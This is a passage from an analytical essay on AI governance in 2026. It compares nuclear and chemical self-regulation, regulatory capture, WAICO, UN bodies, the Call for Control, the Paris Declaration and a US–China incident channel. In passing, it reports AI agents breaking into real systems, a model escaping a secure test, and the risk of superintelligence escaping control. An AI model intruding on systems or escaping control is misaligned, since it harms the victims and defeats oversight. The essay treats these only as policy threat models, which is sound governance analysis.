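The best precedent for effective self-regulation comes from nuclear power. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and by December American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, who include engineers borrowed from other utilities, regularly visit and grade every plant. The institute's head has discussed the grades in front of the utilities' chief executives, which embarrassed those whose plants did poorly. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) because the utilities believed one more accident could ruin them all.

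Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by around 2000. The industry's own inspectors at the institute probably contributed to the decline, but part of it came from tighter rules at the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission and from utilities learning from experience.

They also had outside support. The utilities' insurer required membership and used the grades in setting premiums, and the commission could shut a plant. Both mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where the institute had criticised the management for years without much effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after finding that operators slept on duty. Peer pressure worked much better once the plant was losing money. The institute sent the company's board a scathing letter, and the chief executive and president soon left.

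Most utilities had a regional monopoly, so they could also share safety methods without helping a competitor, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. Insurance would be less useful too. An insurer could charge a developer more if its agents kept breaking into other companies, but no insurer could pay for the damage if a superintelligence escaped control, so premiums can't reflect the full danger.

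The chemical industry tried self-regulation with less support. In December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. At first the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalty for companies that ignored the codes.

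Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996, giving more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies in the programme did not improve faster than those outside it, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly. Companies with high emissions for their size were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

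In later studies, published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that the programme raised members' toxic pollution by about 16% but reduced their accidents by more than half. An explosion damages a company's own factory, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. AI companies may similarly do well at preventing faults that drive away customers, but much worse at reducing the risk of a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

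### Capture in both directions

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, says the dominant American developers are forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere competes with them, but the danger he describes is real, because a safety rule can protect large companies even if nobody wrote it for that purpose. If tests and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it on them, while a company with $200 million would spend 10%.

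Companies sometimes do use standards to keep out competitors. In 1980 an American fire safety association was to vote on allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring in its building code. Steel pipe makers paid for about 230 people to join and attend the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against one of the steel companies. The steel makers may have sincerely believed that plastic was a fire hazard, but the people they recruited decided the vote.

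The charge that companies are acting as a cartel is weaker when they agree to limit the most capable models, since the limit would bind the leaders first and give others time to catch up. The leaders might still welcome it because racing is expensive. Customers would then wait longer for better models while the companies saved money.

Public regulators can also serve the industry they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries often seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Each company has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while the cost to each customer is too small to be worth fighting. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled entry to the American airline industry for four decades. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications to start major scheduled airlines and approved none.

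AI regulators would be especially vulnerable because so few people understand frontier models. Paul Christiano, whom 李 lists as a possible scientific adviser to the companies' body, already advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. People like him may give every organization honest advice, but a regulator that avoided all such connections would struggle to find competent staff.

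Capture is therefore a poor reason to prefer self-regulation, because the companies already run the body that would regulate them. A public agency at least has to explain many of its decisions, and courts or a new government can overturn them. Those protections work only if outsiders can see what the agency is doing and someone outside the industry has the money to challenge it.

### What would make self-regulation credible

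The companies' body would need a penalty that members couldn't escape by leaving. Suppose that, in the worked example, losing membership lowers a developer's payoff by 10 because some customers go elsewhere. A developer that hurries alone gains 13, so it would hurry even if it were certain to be caught. Now suppose that the law forbids anyone outside the body to train or sell frontier models, and that expulsion comes in time to reduce the hurrying developer's payoff to zero. The body would then need only about a 19% chance of catching a developer that hurries to keep two careful developers from hurrying.

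Because Nvidia signed the accord, another possible penalty would be to stop selling chips to a developer, which would soon fall behind without them. But an agreement between competitors and their supplier to cut off a rival could itself break competition law, which is another reason the body would need legal authority.

The auditors would also have to be independent of the companies they audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment that tested how much this matters at 473 factories in Gujarat, India. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely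 report that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The White House Accord calls for outside auditors but has no comparable system for assigning and paying them. The new standards body could create one fairly cheaply.

An AI standards body should also publish what it finds. The nuclear institute keeps its plant reports confidential, which encourages operators to be frank, but means the public must rely on the regulator to notice if the institute becomes too lenient. An AI body could keep technical secrets private and still publish the number of incidents, its test results and the names of companies that refused testing. CAISI would need enough staff and legal access to repeat some of those tests.

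With these changes, the companies would do much of the daily work, but the body would no longer be an alternative to top-down oversight. Like FINRA, it would depend on a public authority to make its members obey. Even then, an American law would have limited power over developers in China, and none of the companies behind the accord or the planned standards body is Chinese. American developers and the president would have little reason to keep a strict limit for long if Chinese developers ignored it.

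## Three attempts by states in 2026 to found international oversight

Rules can bind both American and Chinese developers only if both governments consent, whether willingly or under pressure from others. States tried three routes to such rules in 2026. China founded a new international organisation, the leaders of 20 other countries called for an institution that could set standards and help check that they are met, and the American and Chinese governments took steps towards dealing directly with each other. The United Nations also held its first global meeting on governing AI.

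| | Who takes part | What it can do | What a developer that hurries would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China and Russia | Train people, share technology, align technical standards | Nothing |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 40 experts, and any UN member | Publish evidence and hold meetings | Nothing |
| Institution proposed in the September Call | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission support the idea | Set standards, help with verification, call states together | Some secrecy |
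| Paris Declaration | Nine governments and nine companies | Share test results and warnings | Some reputation |
| US–China channel | The two leading powers | Talk, and report incidents to each other | Nothing directly |

### An organisation that promises few constraints

Chinese premier Li Qiang announced the plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan (The Next Web, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). The United States did not join.

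Eight more countries signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records their signatures, which brought the total to 37. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November. A signature commits a government to little until it ratifies. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first member to do so. Russia's government accepted the agreement later that month, according to Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (2026).

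The agreement commits WAICO to promoting cooperation and keeping AI development "beneficial, safe and fair". WAICO's priority is to help developing countries use AI, through training, technical cooperation and joint research. It will also match countries that need AI with suppliers, encourage open-source software and support the UN's work. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, adds that WAICO will align technical standards so that different countries' systems work together.

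The agreement also sets out WAICO's organs, decision procedures and membership rules. But neither the foreign ministry nor Xinhua mentions any power to inspect a developer, limit a training run or punish anyone. Xinhua describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation, and says joining won't bring unnecessary constraints on a country's AI development. That promise must have made it easier to recruit members. As China presents it, WAICO is an aid and standards organisation that has very little to do with restraining frontier developers.

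Sharing the benefits of AI could in principle make a race less dangerous, because competitors take fewer risks when losing is bearable. If the loser in the worked example could count on 48 instead of 20, two careful developers would each expect slightly more than the 70 that one of them gets by being the only one to hurry. But the benefits would have to reach the competitors themselves. Training engineers in Togo is worthwhile, but it doesn't change what an American company loses if a Chinese one gets ahead.

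### The United Nations' panel and forum

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and report every year on what researchers know. They may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies and researchers. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, with 117 countries in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against.

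A panel without powers could still affect the race by changing what governments believe. In the worked example, hurrying alone beats mutual care only while a hurried system has more than a 57% chance of being safe. If the panel convinced both sides that the chance was lower, trust that the other side would take care could be enough without a fine, as in the 50% version. Climate change gives some reason for caution, because scientists have reported to governments through a similar UN panel since 1990, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions have since grown by more than half. Governments believed much of the science, but each still gained from its own emissions whatever the others did. Beliefs should matter more with AI if the people who cause a disaster expect to die in it.

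The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Participants discussed the widening technological gap between the two AI superpowers and everyone else, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that the leaders of the American frontier developers were absent from that week's gathering, and that the most prominent American chief executive there was the head of Salesforce, a business software company. A forum on governing frontier AI can still discuss who gets access if the developers are absent, but it will learn little about what the next models can do.

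When the UN launched the Dialogue in New York in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* notes that only the United States pushed back, and interprets Kratsios's speech as sceptical even of voluntary agreements. China supported a global framework and sided with developing countries that wanted a say.

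### The Call for Control

Twenty-two leaders signed a statement on 21 September 2026, which the President of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway and Alexander Stubb of Finland head the list. The other signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan, and Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. Kazakhstan had joined WAICO two months earlier, so at least one government saw no conflict between joining WAICO and signing the statement. The published list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

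The leaders were reacting partly to the AI agents that had broken into real systems that summer. They asked companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, because only a government can make a test mandatory. The leaders also asked governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure countries in every region have access to expertise and trustworthy evaluations.

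Their last and most ambitious request was for UN members to build on existing bodies and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. This outlines top-down oversight, but the leaders left the difficult choices open. "Enable verification" could mean publishing a method for counting chips or sending inspectors into a data centre in Texas. They also didn't say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or what would happen if a developer refused to be tested.

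Even the power to convene states could matter in the 50% version of the worked example, where two hurrying developers are stuck because neither wants to change first. A meeting that everyone knows will happen at a particular point gives them an occasion to change together. It would work better if developers had to stop at the threshold until the meeting ended, since otherwise the fastest could use the time to get further ahead. In the 70% version, a meeting alone would achieve nothing, because both developers would hurry again as soon as it ended.

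On the same day, OpenAI proposed international standards led by the United States. This has a practical advantage over the leaders' institution, because the American government, unlike a UN body, has legal authority over most of the leading developers. But the United States could also write standards that suit its own companies. China would have as little reason to trust this arrangement as the American-led body that OpenAI had supported in May, and the many countries without a frontier developer would have less say than in a UN body.

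### The Security Council and the G20

Two days later the UN Security Council met to discuss AI, and the United States again rejected international control. The Council is the one body that could impose duties on every country without a new treaty. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires all states to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A similar resolution could require every government to license frontier developers and report escapes of AI systems.

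Resolution 1540 passed unanimously because all five permanent members of the Security Council feared terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and none had to give up any of its own. A resolution to keep AI out of the hands of criminals might pass for the same reasons. A resolution that limited the leading AI developers would restrain the United States and China, which both hold vetoes, so it could pass only if both accepted it.

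Britain planned to raise the subject at the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2027. The G20's members include the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, so it covers the countries that matter to advanced AI better than any other group discussed here. It has no permanent staff and cannot make law, but it has founded a useful body, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. The G20 created the board at a London summit in April 2009, during the financial crisis. Every year since 2011, the board has published a list of banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, and national regulators make those banks hold extra capital.

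A board for AI could name the developers whose failures would endanger other countries, and leave each government to supervise the developers in its own country. The United States would then not have to accept foreign inspectors. However, the financial board was founded after a crash that had already cost every member a great deal, and regulators in most member countries already had the legal power to supervise banks. No American regulator has such power over frontier developers.

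### What the signatories promised in Paris

The Paris Declaration of 9 November took a different approach by listing governments and companies together. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Five of the nine had also backed the September Call. The companies listed are Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn and Synthesia. Google, Meta and xAI, which signed the White House accord in September, are not on the list, and neither is any Chinese company.

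The signatories promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and collect testing tools in a public library. This could be valuable, because a country can make little use of another's test results without knowing how the testers got them. The signatories expect to work through an existing network of government AI testing institutes whose founding members include the United States. The United States may therefore help develop the tests, even though it rejects international governance.

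They also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This adds little in the European Union, where the law already requires compliance, or in the United States, where the federal government has set hardly any binding standards for frontier models.

The developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves each company to judge what is appropriate. They made a more specific commitment to have mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. This covers the stage that the EU's research exemption may leave out, but the developers did not specify when they would use these mechanisms.

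The signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyberattacks and losses of control, but they agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism would help. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and acknowledged that the law should settle who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage across borders. Clear liability would change incentives more than most of the declaration would, because developers would have to pay for harm to strangers. It would be of limited use against a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

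The declaration contains no limit on capability or computing, no conditions for a pause, no inspectors, no deadline and no penalty. It cites the September Call as part of the groundwork but doesn't repeat the request for an international institution. The signatories may have dropped it to win the companies' support, or to keep Washington from objecting. Seven weeks after the leaders of 20 countries asked for an authority above the competitors, a partly overlapping group agreed on something much closer to self-regulation with government participation.

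### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 the American and Chinese governments said they would work together on guardrails for AI, but a month later The Next Web reported that few details had emerged. In September they reportedly agreed to hold a dialogue and to notify each other of AI incidents, neither of which limits what either country may build. In November, the month of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, President Trump was still telling foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

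The two governments had reached a narrow agreement before. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both sides could easily accept this because neither wanted a machine to make that decision, and neither had to prove anything to the other.

Reporting incidents would have a more immediate use, which is to help governments tell accidents from attacks. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese bank during a test that went wrong, Chinese officials would have to decide whether the break-in was deliberate. Suppose 20% of break-ins by American agents are deliberate, and the Americans promptly report 80% of the accidents but also disguise 30% of the deliberate attacks by reporting them as accidents. A report would then lower the chance that a break-in was deliberate from 20% to about 9%, while the lack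 of a report would raise it to about 47%.

Once governments have a channel for telling each other about incidents, silence looks much more suspicious. It is therefore important that they hear about incidents quickly from their own companies, since American officials can't tell China about an incident they don't know about. OpenAI did not report its RubyGems incident to the EU, although the EU had a legal duty to report in place. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, which is a long time for a foreign government not to know who has broken into its banks' systems.

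The nuclear precedent is encouraging on this point. After the reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union admitted it two days later, only after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. By September, governments had negotiated a convention that requires countries to notify others of accidents whose radiation could cross borders, and both superpowers signed it on the first day. Governments accepted reporting more readily partly because Chernobyl had shown that hiding an accident was hopeless. An AI agent that enters a foreign network also leaves traces, but the victim may not find them or know whose agent left them.

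A government that reports a model's escape from a secure test also reveals to its rival roughly how capable the model is and where the security failed. Each side could limit what it reveals by reporting the effects and the affected systems first and leaving out how the model escaped.

Past channels between Washington and Beijing have also tended to fail when they were most needed. After the American military shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The American and Soviet navies did better under a 1972 agreement on avoiding collisions at sea. Their officers met every year, even after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan froze most other contacts, partly because they dealt with practical problems and kept out of the wider political dispute. An AI channel run by engineers might last longer than one that depends on the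 two presidents getting along.

Brookings, an American research institute that has long held unofficial talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that AI needs both bilateral and global cooperation. Unofficial talks let people try out ideas before governments take positions. They would be particularly useful for deciding what counts as an incident, since neither government has yet had to defend a definition in public.

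### Sovereignty, legitimacy and rivalry

The United States has reasons to object besides wanting to keep its lead. American voters can remove officials who write a bad rule, but they can't remove the staff of an international body, and many of the governments choosing those staff don't hold free elections. A body with real power over AI would also have power over speech, research and defence. Because such a body would be easier to prevent than to abolish, someone who fears a bad global regime more than a race has good reason to refuse at this stage.

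But other countries are sovereign too. If an American company's agents break into a business in Kenya, the Kenyan government has already lost some control over its own territory. And if superintelligence could kill everyone, a developer in California is risking the lives of people who cannot vote there. The argument from accountability therefore supports national control much more strongly for systems whose effects stay within the country than for frontier models.

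China accepts the principle of global governance but has so far avoided most of the obligations that would follow from it. Its officials want a framework that includes every country, while the organisation it founded would place few constraints on members. Nobody knows how much of that support would remain if China were asked to allow inspections of laboratories in Beijing or Hangzhou. The American refusal means that China doesn't have to answer such a request. The United States could test China's sincerity by offering mutual inspections. If China declined, the United States would have given up nothing and would have the stronger argument.

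At WAICO's launch, António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Most people would agree that every nation needs a seat, but it is harder to say how much voting power each should have. WAICO's members, which include both China and Dominica, a country of about 70,000 people, have promised to respect one another as sovereign equals. Equal votes would let countries with a small share of the world's people and almost none of its AI outvote those that have most of both. Votes weighted by computing power would give control to the countries that need restraining. The Paris Declaration raises a different problem, because companies signed it as partners of the governments that are supposed to supervise them.

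Rivalry makes each of these disputes worse. The Next Web contrasts China's offer to developing countries with a "trusted partner" framework that the G7 drew up in June without consulting them. Chinese companies also release many models that anyone can download and run. These models appeal to governments that fear losing access to an American service, and the American AI industry argued bitterly about them soon after the Geneva meetings, as Semafor reports. Poorer countries may gain from being courted by both sides. But a bloc competing for members will hesitate to demand restraint from them, because they could join the other bloc instead.

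### One body or several?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of trade, environmental and security agreements to examine whether one institution would do better than several separate ones. A central body has more political influence, and other organisations adjust their rules to fit. It also saves effort, because a small country can send experts to one set of meetings but not to ten. A fragmented system therefore favours rich countries that can attend everything. A central body also stops governments from taking each dispute to whichever forum is likely to agree with them.

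Large bodies also have serious drawbacks. They are slow to reach agreement. In 1947 about twenty countries agreed on tariff cuts in less than a year, whereas the trade talks that began in 1986 took more than 120 participants over seven years. Suppose an agreement needs everyone's consent and each country has an independent 2% chance of blocking it. Two countries will then agree 96% of the time, WAICO's 38 members 46% of the time, and the UN's 193 members only 2% of the time. Negotiators can respond by asking for less. The 2015 Paris climate agreement has few binding obligations partly because American negotiators wanted to avoid a Senate vote.

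If a government or an industry captures a central body, or its founders design it badly, there may be no other institution to fall back on. Such bodies are also hard to correct. The Security Council, for example, still has the five permanent members that the victors of the Second World War gave it in 1945. Cihon, Maas and Kemp conclude that a well-designed central body would bring real benefits, but that getting stuck with a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. They would watch how the existing institutions interact before deciding whether to centralise.

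That was sensible advice in 2020, but waiting is riskier if superintelligence may be a few years away. The answer also depends on what the bodies are for. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 20% chance of being captured or incompetent. If their job is to raise the alarm about a dangerous model, and all three examine it, the chance that all of them will fail is less than 1%. If each is instead responsible for restraining the developers in its own part of the world, the chance that at least one will fail is 49%, and one unrestrained developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

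It makes sense to have many independent testers and a single agreed limit. The arrangements of 2026 come closer to providing the testers than the limit. The Paris signatories, the EU's AI Office and the UN's panel can all assess risks, and each might notice risks that another has missed, but none of them has a limit that applies in both the United States and China.

### Pressure from countries outside the lead

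The countries behind the Call and the Paris Declaration include some of the richest customers for AI. In the worked example, suppose they always know who hurried and refuse to buy from any developer that wins by hurrying. A developer that hurries alone then expects 70 minus the share of its prize that would have come from those customers. If that share is more than about 19%, the developer does better by being careful when its rival is careful. But if its rival is already hurrying, the share must be above 80% before the developer would rather stop. A large group of buyers might therefore keep careful developers from hurrying, but it could hardly get them to stop once they were all hurrying.

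Even this assumes that the prize consists entirely of sales. If half of it is military and political power, a coalition that accounts for 30% of sales can take away only 15% of the prize. Being the only one to hurry would still be worth 59.5, compared with 57 if everyone takes care.

Some of these countries could apply stronger pressure through the supply of chips. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, gets its mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals that chip factories use with those machines. The Netherlands and Germany signed the Call, and the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. Together the three could slow production of advanced chips everywhere, which would affect American and Chinese developers before either had won. They did not mention this in either text. At the urging of the United States, the Dutch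 government has used its control over ASML's exports to keep the best machines from China. Using that control to restrain the United States would mean confronting the country that protects all three militarily.

Countries have sometimes made rules without the great powers in the hope of shaming them into following. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is the best example. The United States, China and Russia never joined, yet the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared and American forces largely stopped using them. Then Russia used them on a huge scale after invading Ukraine in 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Finland, all signatories of the Call, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared having to fight a neighbour that was not bound by it. Stigma worked on countries that could manage without mines, but it is unlikely to restrain a government that thinks its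 survival depends on superintelligence. A country that gives up frontier AI could also regret doing so if its neighbour does not give it up.

The coalition may be more useful in preparing for a time when Washington and Beijing change their minds. Governments negotiated the nuclear accident convention in five months partly because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting accidents in January 1985, more than a year before Chernobyl. Few governments had paid much attention to the guidelines, but they gave the negotiators a starting point. Norway, Finland and their partners could do the same for AI without anyone's permission, by agreeing on what counts as an incident, trying out inspections in their own data centres and drafting the rules for a body that Washington and Beijing could join later.
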